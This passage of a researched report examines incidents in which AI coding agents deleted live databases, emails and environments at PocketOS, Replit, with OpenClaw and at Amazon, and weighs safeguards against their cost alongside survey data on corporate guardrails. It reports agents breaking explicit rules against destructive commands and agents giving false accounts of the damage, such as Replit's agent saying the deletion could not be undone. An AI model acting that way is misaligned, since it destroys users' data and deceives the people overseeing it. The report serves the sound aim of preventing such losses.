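Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in contact with Crane. But Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible,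 so he spent most of the two days without data waiting for an answer.

### The disputed credential

Crane says he created the token to add and remove web addresses with Railway's command-line program, and didn't know it could also delete live data. He also says nobody could have restricted it, because every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab says it was an "account scoped" token, the broadest kind, and that narrower ones existed, though the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear.

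They are probably describing the same token. Railway's support bot explains in veveeavatar's forum thread, *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, that some commands in Railway's command-line program need an account or workspace token.

Each side is partly right about whether a safer token was available. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens that work only in one workspace or in one environment of one project. A token for the staging environment could not have touched the live database. But these tokens don't restrict what a program can do within that workspace or environment. Railway has no read-only tokens, according to the accepted answer in dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a forum thread from August 2026.

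Crane needed a token to manage the web addresses of PocketOS's services, presumably including the live services. Even a token restricted to the live environment would probably have let the agent delete the live volume.

### What each safeguard would have cost

Several safeguards could have stopped the deletion or limited the harm. The costs below are rough estimates, with time valued at $100 an hour.

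| Safeguard | Who could install it | Rough cost | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the token off the developer's computer | PocketOS | $100 once, plus some inconvenience | No deletion |
| Sandbox with limited network access | PocketOS or Cursor | $800 a year per developer | Probably no deletion |
| Prompt before any remote deletion | Cursor | A few seconds per prompt | Depends on the reader |
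| Tokens limited to certain actions | Railway | Weeks of engineering | No deletion |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Railway | Days of engineering, plus a little storage | Data back within minutes |
| Daily copy stored with another company | PocketOS | $900 in the first year | At most a day of bookings lost |

Delaying deletion was the best-value safeguard. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* lists file storage at 1.5 cents per gigabyte per month. At that price, keeping a 100-gigabyte database for two more days costs 10 cents, or $1 on a disk ten times as expensive. A reply in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that Railway had already built the delay for volumes deleted through its website. Railway extended it to the API within four days of the incident.

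Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete, such as a reply to a text message. That would have stopped the agent, but it would also have interrupted customers' automated scripts, which Abdelwahab says rely on the API acting on requests immediately. A delay lets those scripts keep working.

A sandbox could have stopped the agent from reading the token or from contacting Railway. According to Cursor's documentation, a sandboxed command cannot freely read protected files or contact arbitrary network addresses. But neither limit would have helped if the token was in the project folder and Crane had allowed the agent to contact Railway for other work.

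The estimate for the daily copy assumes that PocketOS keeps 30 copies of 20 gigabytes each, which costs $108 a year to store. Setup might take four hours and a test restore an hour every three months, which adds $800. If a weekend like this one costs $50,000 and the copy prevents nearly all of that loss, the copy pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a loss is at least 1 in 55. It also protects against human mistakes and a dispute with the hosting company. The Railway token should not have access to the copy, since an account token can act on everything in the account.

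PocketOS seems to have lacked these safeguards because Crane misjudged the risk. He writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and he told ABC News that he thought the company was protected. Railway's reasons are less clear. It understood the value of a delay, since it gave one to people using its website, but it left the delay out of its API. Most of the resulting harm fell on customers, though a post with 6.8 million views made the omission a problem for Railway too.

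### What Railway and PocketOS changed

Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab also promised to make the differences between tokens clearer. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) presents the delay as protection against runaway scripts and overeager agents.

Some gaps remain. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), a customer who accidentally replaced a volume learned that the 48-hour delay covers deleted volumes but apparently not wiped ones.

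Crane urged other Railway customers to check their tokens and keep copies of their data elsewhere, and he began working with Railway on improvements. He told ABC News that he would still use AI every day. His post and that interview don't describe any new safeguards at PocketOS, and the accounts from PocketOS and Railway don't mention any change by Cursor.

### Instructions in place of safeguards

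PocketOS had one safeguard against this kind of accident, a set of written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The agent broke them. When Crane asked why, it listed the rules it had violated, in what he calls a confession. The rules were therefore available to the model when it wrote its answer, but an explanation written afterwards is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

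A similar failure had already happened at Replit, a service where people build and run apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app there. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent deleted his live database anyway, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, and wrongly told him he could not undo the deletion.

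Replit had a rollback feature that also reversed database changes, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. The blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried it against the agent's advice and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover. Users should check with the supplier before accepting an agent's account of damage it has caused.

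Replit apps had used one database for both testing and live data, according to SaaStr. Lemkin therefore had no simple setting to keep the agent away from his customers' records. A second database costs little, but Replit had to provide it. Because Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and the database, it could fix the problem without waiting for another company.

Replit responded quickly. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began separating the two databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). SaaStr wrote that the changes dealt with most of the weaknesses it had found. A year later, Replit's documentation still described separate databases for published apps.

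In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, wrote on X that she had lost emails in much the same way. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the session, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent then started deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

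Yue said the weeks of success had made her overconfident, much like the laboratory participants who kept gambling after a run of harmless rounds. The agent then saved her instruction in a file of lasting rules. The instruction is now less likely to be lost, but the model can still fail to follow it. Letting the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have taken minutes to set up and would have protected her email even if the model lost the instruction.

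In 56 of the 290 published reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent did not follow an instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of a long session; some reports involved both problems. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow those that had dropped out of the session.

### The study of 290 reports

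Zhong and colleagues collected reports published from February 2024 to March 2026, so PocketOS came too late to be included. They also studied only agents that misuse files on the user's own computer, not agents that send a deletion request to a hosting company. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub pages where users report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

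They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. They divided the reports into three groups:

- 158 incidents with confirmed harm
- 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent
- 83 weaknesses, which were flaws without a demonstrated effect

In 42% of the incident and exploit reports where the extent of the harm was known, it reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because that symbol is also shorthand for the folder. Restricting agents to the project folder could prevent many such losses, but it would not protect the project itself.

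Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% described harm that was at least partly permanent (23% a total loss and 17% a partial one). Another 29% described harm that took considerable effort to repair, and 31% described harm that was easy to reverse. These percentages are not the odds for an ordinary accident, because almost a quarter of the 207 incidents and exploits were demonstrated attacks, and some involved leaked secrets, which a backup can't undo.

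Agents also often failed to report the damage. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time, as Replit's agent did. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out only later.

Some users had switched off a safeguard for a good reason and then left it off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A setting that switched itself back on after the task would hardly have inconvenienced that user.

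Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes an agent's changes reversible instead of asking for approval in advance. It holds the changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and asks before the agent reads sensitive files. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. YoloFS could not have saved PocketOS's database, which was on Railway's computers, but Railway's 48-hour delay follows the same principle.

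### Why the reports give no loss rate

Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a bypass mode. Comparing these figures can't reliably show how much skipping prompts raises the risk of harm per session, because the 28% covers 13 products over two years and the 25% covers one product at one time. Some of the bypass sessions may also have run in a sandbox. The comparison implies an increase of about 14%, but the true effect could be much larger, or even negative.

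The counts by product are no more useful. Claude Code has 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot has 28, but Claude Code may have had more sessions that could go wrong, or its users may report faults more often.

The share of sessions that cause harm can't be calculated from public reports, because they include neither the total number of harmful sessions nor the number of all sessions. If people published one in every 100 incidents and there were a billion sessions, the 158 published incidents would imply a loss in about 1 in 63,000 sessions. If people published only one in 10,000 and there were 100 million sessions, the rate would be about 1 in 63. The reports don't rule out either rate.

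Public reports are also a biased sample. A founder who has lost all their data has more reason to post about it than a developer who restores a folder in five minutes, so losses probably look more permanent than they usually are. Other cases never become public, because a company would rather not tell its customers or because nobody notices a leaked password. In *Poll*, the programmer Herb Sutter writes that he regularly hears from people in different companies and industries about agents that deleted live data, among other failures.

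Makers of coding tools could supply the missing session counts, broken down by permission mode, sandbox use and access to live data. To count the losses, they would have to follow up a random sample of those sessions, including those that drew no complaint, and ask users what they lost, whether they recovered it and who paid.

Railway could also use its deletion delay to count mistaken deletions by agents. If it recorded which deletion requests came from agents and how many of those the owners reversed, the count wouldn't depend on anyone publicising the mistakes. Dividing the number reversed by the number of agent sessions on its service would give a rate for this kind of loss.

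If a developer's daily risk of a loss were 1 in 20,000, as in the opening sandbox example, researchers would need about two million developer-days to observe 100 losses, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. A company with millions of users could collect that data by following 8,300 developers for a working year. The average size of a loss would take longer to estimate, because a sample of 100 losses would have a 37% chance of missing the one-in-100 loss that accounts for most of the damage.

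## What companies report about guardrails on their agents

PocketOS became known because it lost its data, so researchers also have to survey companies that have not had an accident to learn how many others run agents without safeguards. The official surveys of such companies cover AI in general, not agents specifically. In the best of them, about a quarter of British firms that used or were considering AI had any security practices for it. None of the surveys measures how many firms isolate their agents or can shut them down.

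### Security practices for AI in British firms

The figures with the best sampling come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, the UK government's technology department, which doesn't sell security products. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses for DSIT between August and December 2025. It weighted the answers to represent all UK businesses except sole traders and firms with no IT.

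In the sample, 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos asked these businesses whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks from AI. Of these, 24% said they did, 38% said they did not but might add some within 12 months, and 31% said they did not and had no plans to.

According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, the 38% chose the answer "we may implement these in the next 12 months". DSIT's summary describes them as planning to add practices, which is stronger than the answer they chose.

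The 24% probably understates the share among firms that already use AI, because about a third of the firms surveyed were still adopting or considering it and had little to protect. If every "yes" came from a firm already using AI, the share among those firms would be 35%. The 24% also mainly describes very small firms, since most British businesses have fewer than ten employees.

The question doesn't mention agents or any particular safeguard. A firm could truthfully answer "yes" whether it runs every agent in a virtual machine or has only told staff not to paste customer records into ChatGPT.

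### Policies, purchases and working controls

DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) asked 350 firms that used AI or planned to about their practices, in telephone interviews in January and February 2024. Among the 239 already using AI, 40% had security practices specifically for it. The survey deliberately included a disproportionate number of medium and large firms and did not correct for this, so the drop from 40% to 24% is not evidence of a decline.

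The 150 firms that had such practices or intended to have them gave these answers, among others:

- 27% mentioned firewalls.
- 19% made sure that personal data wasn't shared with outsiders.
- 7% had policies on how staff could use AI.
- 29% didn't know what the practices were or would be.

None of the published answers mentioned a sandbox, approval before an action or a way to stop a running system. This is not surprising, because few firms had agents in early 2024, but it means a "yes" to the general question is weak evidence that a firm had any of these safeguards.

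A company's systems may also not match its written policy. UnitedHealth's policy required a second login check, but the Change Healthcare server didn't have one. Companies can also have security controls without being certified for them. In the 2025/2026 survey, 24% of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, but only 5% said they held the certificate. Nobody inspected the firms' systems to check these survey answers.

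Firms that buy an agent may not know which safeguards come with it. In the 2024 survey, 39% of firms said they didn't expect AI companies to build in any particular security features, and another 33% were unsure.

Buyers who ask about an agent's guardrails may struggle to learn what they are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Ozisik and colleagues, collects what developers disclose about 30 leading agents, including whether they run in a sandbox. Only four had an agent-specific system card, which describes a product's risks and tests, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Some of the others may have good safeguards that their developers haven't described. The researchers asked developers to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and four of the 30 had substantive comments.

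The AI Agent Index website also reports that agents sold to businesses become more autonomous once deployed. It rates autonomy from 1 to 5, where the user approves actions at level 4 and only observes at level 5. Business agents are at level 1 or 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 after deployment. A manager who watched the set-up could easily underestimate how much the finished agent does unsupervised.

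### Human checking

Firms report human checking much more often than security practices. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) is based on interviews with 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, held between February and May 2025. Among those using AI, 67% said they applied significant human input or checking to its outputs or decisions, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

These figures are sound, but they mostly measure people reading text. Of the firms using AI, 85% used it to process or generate language and only 7% used agents. Someone who reads a blog post before publishing it can catch every mistake in it, but an agent may already have acted by the time anyone reads its report.

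The checking was also informal. In 100 follow-up interviews, most firms said someone always reviewed the output, but the reviewer was usually the person who had used the AI, and only a few firms had a set procedure. One large firm that used ChatGPT to save time said no oversight was required. The contrast between developers' survey answers and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people may also overstate how careful they are.

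The table sets out the closest official figure for each main safeguard.

| Safeguard | Closest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | 73% of UK businesses restrict administrator rights (DSIT) | Whether agents have their own, narrower rights |
| Isolation | None | Everything |
| Logging | 30% of UK businesses monitor user activity (DSIT) | Whether the logs separate an agent's actions from a person's |
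| Human approval | 84% of UK firms using AI apply at least some checking (DSIT) | Whether anyone checks before the agent acts |
| Shutdown | None | Everything |

General controls can still limit an agent. An agent usually has its user's privileges, so a firm that restricts administrator rights has some protection even if it has never considered agents.

### Large firms and regulated sectors

Large firms are more likely to have these general controls. In the 2025/2026 survey, 90% of firms with at least 250 employees required a second login check somewhere, compared with 43% of those with fewer than ten. Among the same groups, 76% and 21% had a formal plan for responding to security incidents. Large firms were also more likely to have adopted AI (45%, compared with 21% of all businesses), so they have more AI use to control.

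The main report does not break down security practices for AI by firm size. In the 2024 survey, 31% of the smallest firms using AI had such practices, compared with 40% of all firms using AI. In the adoption research, 87% of both the largest and the smallest firms reported at least some human checking, compared with 77% of mid-sized firms.

There is less evidence on regulated sectors. In finance and insurance, 54% of firms had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 31% of all businesses. Interviewees in healthcare described stricter checks on suppliers. Such firms may also control agents more tightly, but these figures don't measure that.

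### Agents the company doesn't know about

A company can't put safeguards on an agent if it doesn't know its staff are using it. The adoption research was based on interviews with whoever was responsible for technology, and DSIT acknowledges that this misses "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without official approval.

Figures from the ONS, the UK's national statistics office, suggest that this is common. In June 2026, 35% of firms with at least ten employees reported using AI. In a separate survey that May and June, 55% of employees said they used AI for work or education.

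The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of firms and the other is a share of people, and large firms employ many more people. But only 49% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, so firm size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The employee figure also includes the self-employed and people using AI for their own studies, which could explain some of it. The ONS breakdown has no category for agents, so the gap may consist largely of people using chatbots for tasks such as improving an email.

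### Reasons firms give

The 2024 survey asked firms that had no security practices for AI, or did not intend to have any, why not. Judging from the survey's other figures, there were about 140 such firms. Of these, 14% had not considered it or didn't know enough, 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive, 11% said they did not use it widely enough, and 10% said their general security already covered it.

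Assuming each firm gave only one reason, 35% thought extra measures were unnecessary and 14% had never properly considered them. These answers favour the view that firms considered the risk and judged it small, though they don't show that the firms were right. Some interviewees did not work in IT.

Cost, delay and lack of skills are not among the main reasons in that survey. The adoption research has larger figures, but on a different question: 23% of businesses named cost and 60% named limited skills as something that had kept them from adopting AI at all.

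Interviews for the 2025/2026 survey give some idea of how firms weigh cost and delay in security generally. A small health and social care business said it couldn't just hand over £18,000 for new computers because of the economy. A medium-sized transport firm worried that too many measures would make it less competitive and get in the way of people's jobs. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer had pointed out that a new customer database didn't support a second login check, but the firm bought it anyway.

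Evidence on unclear responsibility and pressure to deploy comes mainly from the technology company IBM, whose yearly report on data breaches now covers AI. Only 19% of organisations in the 2026 edition coordinated their governance and security teams, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026). In 2025 IBM wrote that organisations were skipping security in favour of "do-it-now AI adoption", as quoted in American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. The evidence fits IBM's interpretation, but it would also fit if firms skipped security because they saw little risk.

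Customer demands may persuade some firms to adopt safeguards. The share of large firms that required suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year, and one small technology firm told interviewers it was looking into certification only because clients asked. The 41% comes from fewer than 80 large firms, so the true rise could be much smaller or larger. Isolating agents now brings a supplier no visible benefit, but it would help win contracts if customers started asking about it.

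### Surveys by companies with something to sell

IBM's figures are more alarming than the government's. In its 2026 report, 68% of organisations had no AI governance policy in place (35% had none and 33% were still developing one). According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), the research company Ponemon Institute conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries. IBM paid for the research, analysed it and sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

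The sample is a bigger problem than the sponsor. All 602 organisations in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) had suffered a data breach. They may have had worse security than other firms, or been larger and more attractive to criminals. Either way, the 68% can't be taken as representative of companies in general.

Security Management also reports that 38% required approval from the IT department before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% in 2025. This is IBM's closest measure of a working control, but it covers permission to introduce a system, not permission for each of its actions. The figure is also higher than the 32% with a finished policy, so either some organisations require approval without having one, or the two percentages refer to different groups.

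IBM's finding that 92% of organisations lacked basic access controls covers only those that had an AI-related incident, according to Joos (2026), *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. The previous year's figure was 97%, but IBM (2025) reported that only 13% of the about 600 organisations in its study had suffered a breach of their AI models or applications, so the 97% applies to roughly 78 organisations.

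Even for those organisations, the figure doesn't show that missing access controls caused the incidents. If 92% of organisations without an AI incident also lacked access controls, the controls would have made no visible difference. To measure their effect, IBM would have to publish the same percentage for organisations that used AI and had no incident.

The reported cost of a breach depends heavily on which incidents are counted. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average at $4.99 million. In the British government's survey, the median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach or attack was zero, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. The government counts phishing emails that nobody fell for, while IBM studies breaches that exposed data.

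Companies that sell AI, by contrast, benefit if customers think it is under control. IT Brief UK describes a survey for SAP, which sells business software with built-in AI. Of more than 750 IT decision-makers at large UK organisations, 78% said they had clear AI guardrails, over three times the official 24%. The respondents worked for much larger organisations than the typical British firm, and the question covered guardrails for matters such as handling personal information. Both figures could be accurate, but neither measures whether an agent could delete a database.

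Some surveys measure only concern. Darktrace, which sells security software, reports in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 92% of security leaders were concerned about the security implications of AI agents in their workforce. A leader with excellent safeguards could be as concerned as one with none, so the figure doesn't show whether companies have safeguards.

### Whether firms neglect guardrails

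In early 2025, 16% of businesses in DSIT's adoption research used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. Because so few had agents, the official figures don't support the claim that most firms are neglecting guardrails on them. The share using agents has probably grown a lot since then, but in June 2026 only 10% of firms using AI told the ONS that they used it extensively.

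American firms also report modest uses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses between November 2025 and February 2026. Writing and editing was the most common task for generative AI, at 85%, and 66% of firms used AI only to help with tasks, not to replace or create them. A firm that uses AI to draft marketing emails has little reason to use a sandbox, just as it would have little reason to use one for a throwaway prototype.

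There is better evidence that many firms don't understand the AI they use. In DSIT's interviews, firms already using AI were often unclear about the technology behind it, and very few could explain what an agent was. Such a firm can't reliably judge whether its AI does anything sensitive, particularly if a software update lets a familiar chatbot take actions.

Experience may not correct the mistake. In the 2025/2026 survey, 43% of British businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, and the typical one cost them nothing. Like the participants in the laboratory experiments, these businesses have seen many harmless outcomes and few or no disasters. The survey is also too small to reliably include rare disasters. If one business in 10,000 suffered a ruinous loss each year, a sample of 2,112 would have only about a 19% chance of including one.

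### What a better survey would need

Agents were so rare in early 2025 that general business surveys could provide little information about them. The adoption research included only 59 firms that used agents. If half of those had reported using a sandbox, the margin of error would have been about 13 percentage points. To reduce it to five points, DSIT would have needed about 385 firms with agents. Because 1% of businesses used agents, finding that many would have meant interviewing more than 34,000 businesses.

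The American census survey is large enough to ask about safeguards on agents. About 18% of US firms use AI, so if 7% of those used agents, as in Britain, the survey's 117,000 responses would include nearly 1,500 firms with agents. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the survey's latest AI questions cover business functions, training, changes to workflows and reasons for not using AI. A question on safeguards would fit among them. But only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, and those with good controls might be more willing to answer.

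The survey would also have to report results both by firm and by number of employees, because the choice of weighting can make a large difference. Estimates of AI use by US firms at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% in a survey that counted each firm equally to 78% in one that gave large employers more weight (Federal Reserve, 2026). If large firms protect their agents better, the share of firms with a sandbox could be low while most employees work for a firm that has one.

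The questions would need to be much more specific than those in existing surveys. Instead of asking whether a firm has practices for AI, researchers could ask whether its agent with the most access can change live data, whether that agent ran in a sandbox the last time someone used it, who had to approve its actions, and when someone last tested the means of stopping it. Firms could still answer wrongly, so the researchers would need to check the settings at a random sample of firms.

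## Amazon's outages and the cost of reviewing agents' code

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI agent change a live system without the second person's approval that Amazon's engineers normally need. The change caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers used, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Because of its approval rule, Amazon would probably count in a survey as a company with good controls.

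### The agent and the access it had

The agent was Kiro, which Amazon makes and sells to other companies. Four people familiar with the incident told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Employees said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them.

In a rebuttal published the next day, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

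These explanations are compatible, because Amazon doesn't directly dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the newspaper also reported the point about permissions. Amazon's explanation is more useful for choosing a safeguard, because narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever Kiro decided.

But the agent may have made the loss more likely. An engineer with the same permissions might have known not to delete a live environment. If engineers misused excessive permissions in one task in 100,000 and agents did so in one in 10,000, the same configuration error would cause ten times as many losses with agents. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company released no data that would let outsiders check this claim.

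The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It went further in its rebuttal, calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The December outage did little damage. It interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in only one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. Still, a second approval might have taken only a few minutes, and similar permissions on a database service could have led to far more damage.

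Amazon added safeguards anyway, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It says it reviews failures even when they don't affect customers, which can reveal a missing safeguard before a disaster.

### Outages in the shopping business

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note for a meeting about this and other failures. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed among the factors "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

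Amazon responded that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

The two sides may have been counting different incidents. Amazon's statement covers outages within a single week. The briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Someone deleted the note's reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing admission.

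A sandbox would not have helped in the case Amazon describes, because the tool only gave advice and an engineer acted on it. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's error affect more than it should have. Limiting how far any one change can spread would reduce the damage from such errors, whether a person or an agent makes them.

Staff shortages are another possible cause. Engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents because of job cuts, a claim Amazon disputes. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026.

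### The rules that followed

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. It cited the briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shopping business's infrastructure. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The note may have described a plan that Amazon never carried out.

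NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. The report is consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

| Rule | Who it covered | How well established |
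|---|---|---|
| Peer review for access to live systems | AWS | Amazon confirms it |
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers in the shopping business | Financial Times reported it; Amazon denies new approval rules |
| Two reviews and documentation for 90 days | Engineers changing 335 critical systems | NDTV reported it, citing Business Insider |

It is unclear whether the reset ended in June as planned or AWS still requires the peer review. An end date may make a burdensome rule easier to accept, but the risk does not disappear after 90 days. Caution also tends to fade after a disaster even without an end date, as it did among homeowners after floods.

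Amazon's later statements put less emphasis on human approval. In June, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) quoted the company's top security engineer as saying that "humans are not terribly consistent".

An October memo from Amazon's engineering leaders urged developers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible, but called measures such as AI adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The Financial Times had earlier reported a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Such a target rewards people for using AI but not for preventing outages.

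The memo says it is better to judge developers by long-term outcomes. Judging them this way should discourage them from using AI just to meet a target, but it may do little to encourage careful review, because most developers who skip a review will never cause a serious outage.

### Reviewer hours when output doubles

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the product. Review can catch mistakes that would cause harm once the finished code runs on a live system, which a sandbox cannot prevent. But someone has to spend time reviewing every new change.

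The table uses an invented team of 20 developers, five of them senior engineers who do all the reviewing. Each developer produces 20 changes a month, and a review takes 20 minutes. The figures are based on a 160-hour working month and the assumption that larger changes take proportionally longer to review.

| | Review hours a month | Share of each senior engineer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 changes | 133 | 17% |
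| 800 changes | 267 | 33% |
| 800 changes, each 50% larger | 400 | 50% |
| The same, with two reviews per change | 800 | 100% |

A sandbox that takes each developer two minutes a day would cost the team about 13 hours a month in every row.

At $100 an hour, each 20-minute review costs $33. If an outage costs $1 million, review pays for itself if it prevents at least one outage per 30,000 changes. If a failure costs only $1,000, as it might for an internal dashboard, review has to prevent at least one failure per 30 changes. It therefore makes more sense to require extra reviews for critical systems, as the reported reset did, than for every AI-assisted change.

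The $33 estimate is also too low once senior engineers have no time to spare, because an extra hour spent reviewing a dashboard means an hour less for the checkout page, or a quicker review of both.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product.

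The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He et al. attribute only part of the doubling to AI use, a 1.46-fold increase in their main estimate.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped partly by doing more human review, but mostly by relying on automated review:

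- The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Because the total number of pull requests also tripled, roughly nine times as many as before had no human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The reviewers in the invented team would have had to spend twice as long on review, but at this company much of the extra work was approved without comment or got no human review.

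Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. This is good evidence that ordinary quality did not collapse. Automated review may have caught the problems people no longer looked for, or the human reviews that disappeared may have been catching few problems. But there were three times as many pull requests, so developers still reverted about three times as many changes.

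Code review has also become less thorough elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% on the others. Comments on the others may have fallen because reviewers had less time for all code, or because some of that code was also written by AI but showed no sign of it.

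*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-source projects, contributions co-written with AI reached the product faster than those written by people alone, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews. This does not prove carelessness, because developers may give AI simpler tasks, or may check its work themselves before submitting it, and those checks would not be recorded as reviews.

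Review records also show little about how well people read the code. Salerno and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code with an AI label but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

### Why reverts can miss a disaster

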